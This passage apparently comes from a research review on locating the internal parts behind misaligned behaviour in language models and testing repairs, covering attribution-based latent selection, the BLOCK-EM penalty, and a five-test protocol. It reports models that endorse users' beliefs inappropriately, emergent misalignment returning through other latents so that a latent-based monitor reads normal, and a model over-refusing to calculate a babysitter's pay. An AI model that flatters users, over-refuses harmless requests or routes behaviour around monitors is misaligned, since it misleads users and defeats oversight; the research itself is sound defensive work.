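This score estimates how much the loss on that answer would rise if the latent were set to its average activity. Attribution patching gives this estimate, with the average as the end point. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, so that contributions from latents that only help the model write fluently tend to cancel out.

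The gradient alone would rank latents differently. Suppose one latent has a slope of −0.5 and is at its average activity, while another has a slope of −0.2 and is 3 units above its average. Turning up the first could do more to produce the answer, but it scores 0. The second contributes to the answer the model gave, and scores 0.6. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding latents to steer with, and attribution for finding what caused an answer.

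They compared the top 100 latents from the old and new methods in two models, one trained on inaccurate health information and one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers for the first model and 148 for the second. In both models, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also show the typical range of effects from random latents. A gradient helped to choose the latents, but the evidence for their influence came from the separate steering tests.

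The same latent ranked first in both models. Turning it up produced provocative, extreme language and increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, the largest effects of any latent tested. This makes it an obvious candidate for monitoring, but steering is limited evidence of a specific cause, because a direction that makes a model more inflammatory in general may worsen many behaviours without being the usual source of any one of them. The study used only steering and didn't test whether a model trained to avoid this latent would stay well behaved.

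### When the behaviour finds another route

A related experiment did train a model while holding located latents in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first selected latents whose activity changed during a harmful fine-tune. They then kept those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the harmful one. During a new fine-tune they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

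$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2 \Big].$$

Here $z_k$ is a latent's activity in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. The set $K^+$ contains latents whose activity rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains latents whose activity falls with it. The penalty applies only when a latent moves in the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

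The training data contained deliberately bad advice on one subject, and the model was supposed to learn it without becoming harmful elsewhere. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment on other questions by an average of 93 per cent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1 per cent. By the usual standards, choosing parts by their causal role worked here.

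With prolonged training, however, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence, including activation patching, consistent with a move to other latents or layers. The formula permits this because it does not penalise changes that leave the chosen latents alone. A monitor limited to these latents could therefore show normal readings while the behaviour returned through other parts of the model. The work on Mistral and Llama, in which circuits moved during fine-tuning, suggests the same risk. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's case, the training objective also discouraged the model from using the original latents.

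These experiments may also make localization look easier than it is, because the harmful medical and financial models are narrow fine-tunes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that researchers can work out the subject from them. An unwanted behaviour that emerged from broad training, mixed with thousands of useful ones, might leave a much fainter trace. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect their older method, which compares activity between two models, to do worse in that setting.

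### Does a repair have to reach the cause?

One reply to these doubts is that a repair doesn't need to touch the cause if it works and lasts. People who use a model are affected by its answers, whichever heads produce them. Pinpoint tuning reduced apologies even when the heads to tune were chosen at random, and CAST improved safety without trying to find the source of unsafe answers. In the medical experiment, three examples in the prompt prevented most of the unsafe answers without access to the model's internals.

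On this view, gradients are attractive for choosing parts because they take little compute. Cai and colleagues report that testing one head by ablation takes about 67 seconds with 100 prompts. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B would therefore take about 19 hours, and ablation gave no average improvement over the gradient factor alone. But choosing parts at random takes no compute, so a gradient score is worth using only if it beats random choice by enough to matter.

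Nobody can test every input, but an engineer who knows that a repair removed the mechanism behind a behaviour has some reason to expect the repair to hold on untested prompts. A repair that adds a correction on top of the old mechanism gives less reassurance, especially if the developer releases the weights, because other people can then retrain the model. The repair to apologies shows that success in one format can be weak evidence of success in another.

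This is a good argument for caring about causes, but there is only mixed evidence that repairs last because they reach the cause. In LACUNA, edits to planted weights lasted longer only for some kinds of data, and the experiment had no random control. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, edits to random components also resisted relearning. For now, knowing the cause can't replace testing whether a repair lasts, and a repair that passes that test shouldn't be rejected just because its location is arbitrary.

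But the reply doesn't apply to every use of localization. A developer who says that dangerous knowledge is gone is making a claim about the inside of the model, and good behaviour alone doesn't establish it. A monitor depends on location even more directly. It is useful only if the behaviour cannot occur without changing the parts it monitors, and a successful repair at those parts doesn't show this.

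### A protocol for testing located repairs

Five tests would separate most of these possibilities. None needs a new method, but the studies above each ran only some of them.

1. *Random-region control.* Repeat the repair on random sets of parts, matched in size, type and spread over layers, with a separately tuned learning rate. If location makes no difference, the located set will beat all of $n$ random sets with probability $1/(n+1)$, so it takes 19 random sets to bring this down to 5 per cent without further assumptions. Measure side effects for the random sets as well as success.

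2. *Joint removal.* Before the repair, remove all the located parts together and compare the damage with the removal of equally large random sets. Then search for backups by ablating other parts while the located ones are absent. If the behaviour survives, the located parts are not necessary for it, and a monitor should not rely on them. Also measure behaviours that nobody meant to change.

3. *New formats.* Choose the test formats before the repair and keep them out of both localization and training. For sycophancy, these could include stated opinions and false premises as well as direct objections. Judge written answers, since multiple-choice margins can mislead. For refusals, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring attack success together with over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. One of the fully trained models in the CAST study refused to calculate a babysitter's pay, which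 a test made up only of harmful prompts would have missed.

4. *Relearning.* Retrain the whole model briefly, once on harmless data and once on a few examples of the old behaviour, and record how many steps it takes for the behaviour to return on other examples. Do the same after repairs to random parts and after full training, starting from equal levels of success. CAST, the 17-head repair and the latent attribution study all omit this test. The prolonged training in BLOCK-EM comes closest to it, and that is where the repair began to fail.

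5. *Fresh localization.* After the repair and again after the relearning test, repeat the causal search over the whole model, including parts that the first search rejected. Run the search several times on the unchanged model too, to find out how much the ranking varies by chance. If new parts have become important, the old map has expired even if the model still behaves well. A team that uses the map for monitoring has to repeat this search after every later update to the model.
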